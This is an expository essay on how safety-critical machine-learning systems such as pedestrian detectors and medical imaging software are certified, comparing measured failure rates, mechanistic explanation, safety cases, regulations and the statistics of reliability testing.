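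However, engineers can gain this knowledge without looking inside the network. An engineer who suspects that clothing colour matters can recolour the shirts in the test images and run the detector again to see whether the output changes. But somebody has to think of testing shirt colour first, and inspecting the network might reveal a dependence that nobody had suspected. The case for requiring inspection therefore depends on how often it finds triggers that a varied set of external experiments would have missed. There is little evidence on this so far. Barez and colleagues say that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

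### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have argued about a similar question since 2007, when Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that medical researchers normally need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. They need to show that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present, and that some mechanism links the two. A correlation alone isn't enough because it might come from chance, bias or a third factor that produces both. Researchers also can't rely only on a plausible mechanism, since another process in the body might cancel out its effect.

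Ignaz Semmelweis is a common example. In Vienna in the 1840s, he had doctors disinfect their hands before they examined women in labour, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many colleagues still rejected his explanation, partly because it fitted no mechanism they accepted, and the practice became standard only after germ theory provided one. The case supports Russo and Williamson's view as a description of how doctors decide what to accept, but it gives less reason to follow that view as advice, because Semmelweis was right about handwashing and women kept dying while doctors waited for a mechanism.

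The best-known critic is Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who defends evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks clinical trials above other evidence. Howick's case rests on examples like London's. In one, heart attack patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. A large trial then found that some of the drugs increased deaths. This example also shows the risk of relying on a mechanism that nobody had tested. Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning if it leaves no gaps between the treatment and the outcome and allows for the body's complexity. Others, including Veli-Pekka Parkkinen and several co-authors, want doctors to assess evidence of mechanisms alongside trials.

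Defenders of the thesis say the successful drugs are consistent with it, because it requires researchers to have evidence that a mechanism exists but not to know its details. Several good trials can supply that evidence by ruling out the other explanations. On this view, doctors were entitled to believe that aspirin worked long before they knew how.

That reply makes the thesis more plausible but much less useful for certifying a detector. Everyone agrees that some mechanism leads from the pixels to the box labelled "pedestrian", and the dispute is over which one. The thesis's warning about third factors still applies to detectors. In its test images, the orange-shirt detector draws boxes wherever there are people, but only because people and orange shirts always appear together.

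### Repair and accountability

Rushby thinks aviation has a good safety record partly because investigators search every accident and incident for underlying causes, and regulators apply the lessons in later standards. A failure rate does little to help an investigator find a cause. If a car hits someone in a grey coat at dusk, the developers need to know whether the detector failed because of the coat, the light or a smear on the lens. They will probably retrain the network on similar images, but they have to decide in what respect the images should be similar. If the coat was the cause and they add pictures taken at dusk, every car will still have the fault.

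Knowing the cause of a failure doesn't guarantee a repair. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers who have correctly located a mechanism still may not be able to control the behaviour it produces. When they disable one part of the network, other parts can take over, and a change that works in one setting may fail in another. Even if a repair seemed to work, the developers would have to test the detector again.

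An explanation can also help the person who has to act on an output. A doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), argues that opacity stops clinicians from testing a system's outputs against their own knowledge and experience. A radiologist who learns that the software is responding to a surgical clip can overrule it. A driver has no time to do this, so in a car the explanation helps with the investigation afterwards. A court deciding whether the manufacturer should have foreseen a collision will want to know what the detector was responding to, and the manufacturer may be unable to say if the model is opaque.

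Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought several of these arguments to a wide audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He claims that many safety-critical and financial businesses do not use AI models because developers can't "fully set the limits on their behavior" and a few mistakes could do great harm. Opacity is also a legal obstacle in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei argues that better interpretability would make it easier to bound the range of possible errors.

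A bound of that kind would be worth more to a regulator than a low failure rate, because it might establish that the detector never misses an upright adult within 20 metres in daylight, whereas a rate measures how often it misses someone. But none of the successes that Amodei describes bounded a model's errors. Researchers had found millions of concepts inside a language model, traced some of the steps by which it reached its answers, and used interpretability tools to help find a flaw that colleagues had planted. The claim about safety-critical uses is also too sweeping for machine perception, since robotaxi companies and radiology departments already rely on opaque networks.

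Amodei also did not want governments to require mechanistic explanations yet. He considered the methods too undeveloped for a law to specify what companies should do, and asked only that companies disclose how they use them. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose faults within five to ten years. His essay is therefore better support for investing in explanation than for making it a condition of use today.

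### Parts that nobody fully understands

Engineers trust many parts on test evidence. A carmaker buys bolts by the million, tests a sample from each batch and installs the rest. Supporters of the mechanism view can answer that the sample is informative only because metallurgists know that bolts of the same alloy and heat treatment behave alike, and that load, temperature and corrosion break them. Engineers have no comparable theory of which street scenes are alike to a neural network.

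Bought-in software is a harder case because engineers sometimes build it into critical systems without knowing how its makers developed it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a precedent for machine learning. Their engineering tradition requires nearly complete understanding of a critical component, which they consider infeasible for a neural network. They therefore recommend trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler runtime monitors. But a monitor that checks for missed pedestrians usually has to perceive pedestrians too, so it faces the same difficulty. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), also by Bloomfield and Rushby, explains that a self-driving car acts on a model of its surroundings built by a learned perception system, and that on this view nobody can assure the model's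 accuracy.

Critics can also use aviation as evidence against this view. Rushby concedes that, for DO-178B, "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". Experienced companies, a strong safety culture and slow changes in design may explain part of its record. If so, regulators trust the standard largely because aircraft that met it have rarely failed, which is how London wants them to judge software. Defenders can reply that this record was achieved with a method that includes requirements and reviews, so it is not evidence of what would happen without them.

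Rushby also reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests a limit to mechanistic explanation. An assessor could learn from it what the detector computes, but would still have to know what the detector should compute in fog, or when a child is half hidden behind a parked van.

The most damaging objection is that a full account of the mechanism is unattainable, and supporters of the view now largely accept this. Valentin and colleagues write that modern networks are too high-dimensional, non-linear and entangled for anyone to explain every decision. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis often identifies one route by which a network reaches its output without showing whether there are others. If regulators required a full account, they could not approve any camera-based detector for the foreseeable future.

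If an available system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, waiting ten years for an explanation would allow 10,000 preventable deaths. Supporters of waiting can reply that the figure of 1,000 rests on test results that may not predict how the system performs in use. This reply is strong against a developer who has only a test set, but weaker against one with years of accident records from the streets where the system will operate.

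### Necessary conditions

Some supporters have responded by asking for less than a full explanation. Valentin and colleagues want developers to show that a model meets certain necessary conditions. In their example, a network locates a runway in a camera image. Its internal features must separate into those that track the runway itself, such as its edges and markings, and those that track incidental matters such as haze or colour, and its output must depend mostly on the first kind. They offer this as evidence for the European aviation regulator, EASA, whose guidance calls for monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

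A developer of the pedestrian detector would have to find internal features that respond to heads, limbs and posture regardless of clothing, then disable those features to show that the reported boxes depend mainly on them. The orange-shirt detector would fail this test. The developer would not need to trace how the network recognises a limb.

Passing the check is stronger evidence that a detector is sound if faulty detectors usually fail it. Suppose 10 percent of detectors rely on a misleading cue, and 95 percent of the others pass. If only 20 percent of the detectors that rely on a misleading cue pass, the chance that a passing detector relies on one is 2.3 percent, down from 10 percent. If 90 percent of them pass, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent. Finding out which case applies requires trying the check on detectors with known faults. The runway study gives some reason for caution,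 since a clearly less accurate version of its network did about as well on the check as the better one.

Someone must also decide which features are relevant. Valentin and colleagues select features that appear equally often in images from four sources, but acknowledge that this method would fail if all four shared an irrelevant property, such as clear skies. If every city in a pedestrian data set had striped crossings, the method could wrongly classify a feature that responds to the stripes as relevant to recognising pedestrians.

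Even a perfect check of this sort could only rule detectors out. A detector that looks for heads and limbs, as it should, may still do it badly and miss one person in fifty at dusk. An assessor who imposes necessary conditions therefore still needs a measured failure rate before allowing the detector on the road.

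## The view that testing and explanation belong in one safety argument

Most safety engineers, and most regulators who have written rules for learned software, want both measured failure rates and mechanistic explanations. A rate measured on some streets may not hold on others, and an explanation does not show how often the detector fails. The developer therefore puts both into a safety case, along with the limits on where the car may drive and the equipment that takes over when the detector fails.

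### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, by day and night, at up to 50 kilometres per hour, but never in fog or snow. The top claim in its safety argument is that missed pedestrians will cause at most one death per 20 million hours of driving. Koopman reports in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that 7,522 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022. Americans drive 96 billion hours a year, so that is about one death per 13 million hours. The national figure includes motorways, where few people walk, so the company should compare its taxis with human drivers in the same city.

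The company splits the claim into parts that it can test:

R = d × u × f

R is deaths per hour, and d is the number of dangerous misses per hour, meaning misses that last long enough for the car to keep driving towards someone in its path. u is the chance that the runtime monitor also fails to brake, and f is the chance that the collision is fatal. If there is one dangerous miss per 20,000 hours, the monitor fails one time in 100, and one collision in 10 is fatal, then R is one death per 20 million hours.

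| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays in its operating domain | Map limits, tests of its fog and snow sensing | Fog that forms faster than the taxi can pull over |
| The detector makes at most one dangerous miss per 20,000 hours | Test drives in the city, with misses counted by light, weather and type of pedestrian | Too few night drives, or too few wheelchair users |
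| The detector responds to people, not to clothing or background | Altered test images, inspection of internal features | A dependence that nobody thought to test |
| The monitor brakes in 99 of 100 dangerous misses | Track tests with dummies and the detector switched off, a study of shared causes | Conditions that defeat camera and radar together |
| Stopping is safe when the monitor triggers | Track tests, records of rear-end collisions | Stops that block a junction or a fire engine |
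| The company will notice if a claim stops being true | Logs of near misses, a limit at which it suspends the service | Misses that leave no trace in the logs |

Splitting the claim makes it possible to collect the evidence. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would need almost three years to drive 20 million hours but only one day to drive 20,000.

The claim about clothing and background helps show whether the measured failure rate will hold when conditions change, although someone who trusts only failure rates might leave it out because it has no number attached. Suppose the company finished its test drives in September. In January people will wear dark coats and hoods, and the measured rate will hold only if the detector does not depend on summer clothes. The company could spend a winter testing with safety drivers on board, or it could change the clothing in its summer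 images and show that the detector still finds everyone. If neither kind of evidence is convincing, it can restrict the taxis' operating domain to the warmer months until it has winter data.

Multiplying the three figures is valid only if u describes the monitor's performance when the detector has failed. The radar might miss one pedestrian in 100 overall but one in 10 of those half hidden by parked vans, the same people the camera tends to miss. The result would then be about one death per 2 million hours, more than six times the human figure, although neither component had become worse. This is why the table includes a study of shared causes as well as track tests.

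### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

Some monitors check the detector's inputs for problems such as a dirty lens, or fog that has taken the car outside its operating domain. Others compare the detector's outputs with radar or earlier frames, since a pedestrian who was on the crossing a tenth of a second ago can't have vanished. Some newer monitors read the network's internal features. Engineers can also write a perception contract, which specifies how much perception error the rest of the car can tolerate.

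In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to detect inputs from outside the operating domain and keep the system safe when they occur. It concedes that this is fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers and much harder when they are images. A monitor that checks only for listed conditions would also not catch Koopman's orange-shirt detector missing a pedestrian in a grey coat on a clear day, because that scene is well within the operating domain. A radar might catch that failure, because it doesn't register colour.

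Monitors can also cause accidents. If the radar brakes needlessly once per 1,000 hours, the taxi makes 20 needless emergency stops for each dangerous miss. If another car hits the taxi from behind in one of every 100 such stops, the monitor causes one rear-end collision per 100,000 hours and prevents about five collisions with pedestrians. A more sensitive monitor that braked needlessly ten times as often would cause ten rear-end collisions while preventing the same five pedestrian collisions. It might still be worth having, because hitting a pedestrian usually does more harm, but the company would have to justify it.

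The fallback needs its own evidence for the same reason. Koopman points out that robotaxis stopping in a traffic lane to reduce their own risk can block emergency vehicles, or block a junction during a power cut.

### Safer than human drivers on average

Even if the company proved its top claim, Koopman would want more before calling the taxis acceptably safe. Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would be right to object, since far fewer children die this way today. Koopman calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, meaning a set of incidents that share an identifiable feature.

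In a second, less extreme example, robotaxi passengers never die, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise to about 22,600 a year, just over half of all road deaths today, so total road deaths could still fall by more than 17,000 a year. People who could afford the ride would benefit, while more pedestrians would be killed.

Averages also describe the past. A company may have a good record over millions of miles and then install a software update that introduces a serious fault. Koopman therefore rejects the idea of optimising a single figure and borrows the economist Herbert Simon's notion of satisficing, which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all. The requirements include:

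- no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars;
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users;
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall;
- obedience to traffic law, except where a reasonable driver would depart from it;
- conformity with industry safety standards.

A car that is far better than human drivers on the first requirement can't use the surplus to make up for failing another.

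The examples show that the distribution of deaths matters. They are a weaker reason to treat every requirement as absolute, partly because Koopman relies heavily on predicting how the public would react to headlines. A regulator who kept the cars in the school-zone example off the road would be accepting 30,000 extra deaths a year. Koopman allows that meeting the other requirements may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. That trade-off is easy to defend if the hot spot can be fixed, for example by making the cars slow down near schools, but much harder if it can't.

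Someone who trusts failure rates can also accept most of this and measure more of them, by counting deaths for each group and red lights per thousand hours. But they may overlook the group that matters, as with the asthma patients in the pneumonia project, so choosing the groups requires some understanding of what makes the detector fail.

### Rules for cars

None of the main rules and standards sets a failure rate for the perception system itself. Most either do not mention "explainability" or use the word to mean information given to people, rather than an account of a network's internal workings.

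A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required an automated car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, but it sets no numerical threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case its "center of gravity" and notes that authorities could demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. Japan's representative similarly said in March that the drafts rely more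 on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

A companion regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals is still pending. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of its notice.

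The European Union's own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a numerical target. Their indicative criterion for the whole vehicle is one death per 10 million hours of operation, about a quarter of the US rate for human drivers, but a manufacturer may justify a different measure. In 2026 the EU added separate specifications for automated valet parking.

Engineers who write a safety case for a car draw on more detailed standards. ISO 21448 (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. The company sets its own acceptance criterion and uses it to work out how much testing to do. The standard requires engineers to know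 that low sun blinds the detector, but not which internal features stop working when it does.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to set safety requirements for a learned component and manage its training data. It treats explainability as one of several properties that can support the safety argument. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, an independent assessment of it, and indicators that show when a claim is no longer true. It sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of tests to the company.

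These approaches rely heavily on the company's own processes. A Dutch paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among submissions to the UN's talks on AI, favours a system that would not require AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. A company could then repair a faulty detector quickly, but only its own checks would prevent it from introducing a new fault just as quickly.

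### Rules for aircraft

EASA's concept paper departs from the tradition of approving aviation software without a failure rate. For a learned component, EASA wants the applicant to choose metrics for estimating the probability of each failure that matters for safety. The aircraft system must be at least as safe as a conventional equivalent, so existing targets still apply to the system as a whole.

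EASA currently does not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where an error could contribute to the most serious failures. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower level because an independent component backs it up. Until it has more experience, EASA does not allow this for parts of a learned component.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. Pilots need only the information that helps them in flight, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more, including causal links between inputs and outputs and the limits within which the model works. This more detailed information is closer to a mechanistic explanation than anything in the rules for cars. However, EASA wants developers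 to open the black box only "as much as practicable" and warns that current technology may not meet some of its objectives.

EASA also wants evidence that the operating domain contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method that EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into cells and check the data and the model's stability in each. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions, each split into five ranges, give almost 10 million cells, most of which will contain no test images.

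The concept paper is guidance, not law. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue that extends the guidance to systems that may operate with no human present. The binding framework is to come from a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act and published in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each field of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and described transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

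The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or track its processing and decisions. Read literally, that would exclude every camera-based network available today. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes a middle position, adding requirements for learned systems because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover them.

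### The EU AI Act and medical devices

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs. Providers must also supply instructions that give the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves the figure to the provider. A hospital would learn from the instructions how many tumours a system missed in testing, but not necessarily what the network looks for.

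Neither article applies yet. The technical standards were late, so the EU postponed both articles in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. The European Commission can lift individual requirements where a product's own safety law gives equal protection.

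The pedestrian detector falls outside both articles, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

In the United States, the FDA has no general accuracy threshold for AI devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked manufacturers for test results with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group, and for a description of the model and its data. Manufacturers may also ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, which lets them retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts defined explainability as the degree to which people can understand the logic behind an output. They expect manufacturers to communicate that logic when it is available.

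US law rewards explanation in one case. Software that advises a doctor can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so a tumour detector that reads scans can't qualify.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Numerical failure rate | What the developer must explain |
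|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Global rules adopted, companion regulation pending | None; competent and careful driver | The safety case, to authorities |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force | Indicative: one death per 10 million hours | The system's design, to authorities |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Company sets its own | Conditions that trigger failures |
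| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Company sets its own | Whatever the safety argument relies on |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | None | The safety case, to an independent assessor |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, third issue proposed | None for the component; system as safe as a conventional one | How results arise, in most detail to engineers and investigators |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Aims to maintain current safety | Function, limits, assumptions and outputs |
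| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | None; provider declares accuracy | How to interpret and use outputs |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft issued 2025 | No general threshold | Performance, data and, when available, logic |

### Confirmation bias

A company that writes a safety case is looking for evidence that its product is safe, and so tends to find it. The developers of the pedestrian detector, for example, might try several ways of altering the clothing in their images and report only the one that the detector handled best. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases for this bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

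The usual example is a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had failed to identify the dangers that destroyed it. The people who prepared the case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They inferred safety from a low failure rate, so the accident also shows the danger of relying on a good record alone.

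Haddon-Cave's review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, so that the people who operate the equipment would read them. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write down every doubt that could defeat a claim, then either answer it or admit that it remains. The last column in the taxi company's table is there for this purpose. An independent assessor can add doubts that the company would prefer to leave out, though an assessor paid by the company has some reason to be lenient.

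Measuring failures in service offers better protection, provided the company commits in advance to a limit on dangerous misses. If the detector's true rate is one dangerous miss per 20,000 hours, the chance of five or more in the first 20,000 hours is only about 1 in 270. The company can promise before launch to suspend the service if that happens, when it doesn't yet know whether it will have to. But the limit works only for misses that somebody notices. A taxi that passes half a metre from an undetected pedestrian may record nothing unusual, so people also have to review a random sample of uneventful drives.

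## How much testing a failure rate requires

The taxi company's safety case depends on showing that its detector makes at most one dangerous miss per 20,000 hours. To show this, the detector has to run without a dangerous miss for long enough that a detector over the limit would almost certainly have made one. A run of 20,000 hours is too short, because a detector exactly at the limit has a 37 percent chance of completing it without a dangerous miss, and one that is twice as bad still has a 14 percent chance.

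### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial may be a decision, a mile, an hour or a patient. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Since e⁻³ is very nearly 0.05, pn must be about 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The taxi company therefore needs 60,000 hours without a dangerous miss, which its 1,000 taxis can drive in three days. Testing the top claim of one death per 20 million hours directly would require 60 million hours without a death, which would take the same fleet more than eight years.

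If the true rate were any higher than the bound, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that this detector's rate is below the bound. An assessor can assign a probability like that only by adding beliefs held before the test, as described below.

In clinics, the number of test cases required is often manageable because the acceptable failure rates are higher. If a regulator wanted software to miss at most 1 cancer in 100, the developer would need to test it on 300 cancers without a miss. In a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, finding 300 cancers would require screening about 50,000 women.

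### Comparing cars with human drivers

The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes much less driving.

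| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if the car is 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

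The figures in the last row are so large because chance alone makes the number of deaths vary. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a car that is 20 percent safer about 43. The difference of 11 is barely more than the car's total could vary by chance, so a car that is 20 percent safer would pass the test only half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles. If the car is only 5 percent safer, it takes 215 billion, about as far as all Americans drive in four weeks. If the car is twice as safe as human drivers, under 2 billion miles could be enough to show that it is safer.

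Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars now seems small, and a later section covers how far robotaxis have driven. At 25 miles per hour, the taxi company's 1,000 taxis would cover 275 million miles in about 18 months. But if they were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill three people on average in that time, so the company would be exposing the public to the risk it was trying to rule out. Safety drivers would reduce that risk, but the company would then have to judge which of their interventions had prevented a death.

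The comparison also treats the human rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures omit about 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes. The human death rate had also fallen, from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to the 1.09 they used. At the 2026 rate of 1.02, the required failure-free distance rises to 294 million miles. A developer could measure crashes instead of deaths, but fewer minor collisions do not necessarily mean fewer fatal ones.

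### After a death

Most long tests will include some failures. With k failures in n trials, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time. Writing μ for the expected number of failures, pn, the condition is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05

With no failures, μ is 3, as before. One failure raises it to 4.74 and two raise it to 6.30.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to match human drivers | Bound after 275 million miles, in deaths per 100 million |
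|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.09 |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.73 |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.29 |

A single death therefore adds 160 million miles to the required test. Even good cars would find it hard to pass a test that allows no deaths. A car twice as safe as a human driver has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance.

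The company also has to set its stopping rule before testing begins. Suppose it plans to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, but to continue to 435 million if one person has. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Each further extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass.

### One failure in a billion hours

Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. One aircraft flying nonstop would take 342,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. That implies about 100 million total flight hours.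 Even if the fleet flew all those hours without a catastrophic failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per 100 million hours, thirty times the target.

They also work out what a clean record tells someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one in a million chance of a billion. To have an even chance of a billion, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without a failure.

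Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

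One way around the problem, which both papers consider, is to keep finding and fixing faults, then extrapolate the improvement. But testers find the common faults early and are left with rare ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one small program, they found that exposing the last fault that had to be fixed would take 340,000 years.

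Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an earlier account of this work, explains why nobody can rely on that figure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Testing also can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that safety requires. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The taxi company has the same difficulty showing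 that its camera and radar fail independently.

Butler and Finelli thought the only options were to relax the requirements or to stop trying to measure whether software meets them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought their basic message was right, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

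Butler and Finelli apply the word "ultrareliability" to rates below one failure per 10 million hours. American drivers cause about four deaths in that time, so testing can just about show that a system matches them. The EU's indicative criterion for fully automated vehicles, one death per 10 million hours, is on the ultrareliability boundary. Butler and Finelli also assumed that test systems would usually be too expensive to run more than ten copies, but a taxi company can run thousands and earn fares with them. A company with a large fleet can therefore demonstrate a death rate well below that of human drivers, but only after carrying passengers for years without that proof.

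### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about a car before its road test, and Bayesian inference can take that knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate. If a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can make an unsafe car look safe.

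Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for a probability, θ, that the car meets an engineering goal, ε, such as one death in 10 billion miles. The assessor also gives a failure rate that no car could beat, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Many priors are consistent with those two beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car after the test, and reports that confidence.

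If nobody has died in the test, the least favourable prior allows only two failure rates. A car that meets the goal only just meets it, which makes its clean record as unsurprising as possible for a bad car by comparison. A car that misses the goal is only just worse than the required limit, p, so it too has a good chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is within the limit is

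θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this equal to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal, ε, to a hundredth of it. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car meets the goal. Out of 1,000 designs judged with that confidence, 900 would meet the goal and 100 would be slightly worse than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, 893 of the 900 good designs and 47 of the 100 bad ones would have had no deaths. Of these 940 designs, 95 percent would be good.

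| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

Strong prior confidence therefore cuts the 275 million test miles by three-quarters, but an assessor who thinks the car is as likely as not to meet the goal still needs nearly all of them. The required mileage depends so heavily on the prior that the assessor in the last row, who starts out 95 percent confident, needs no road test to reach that level.

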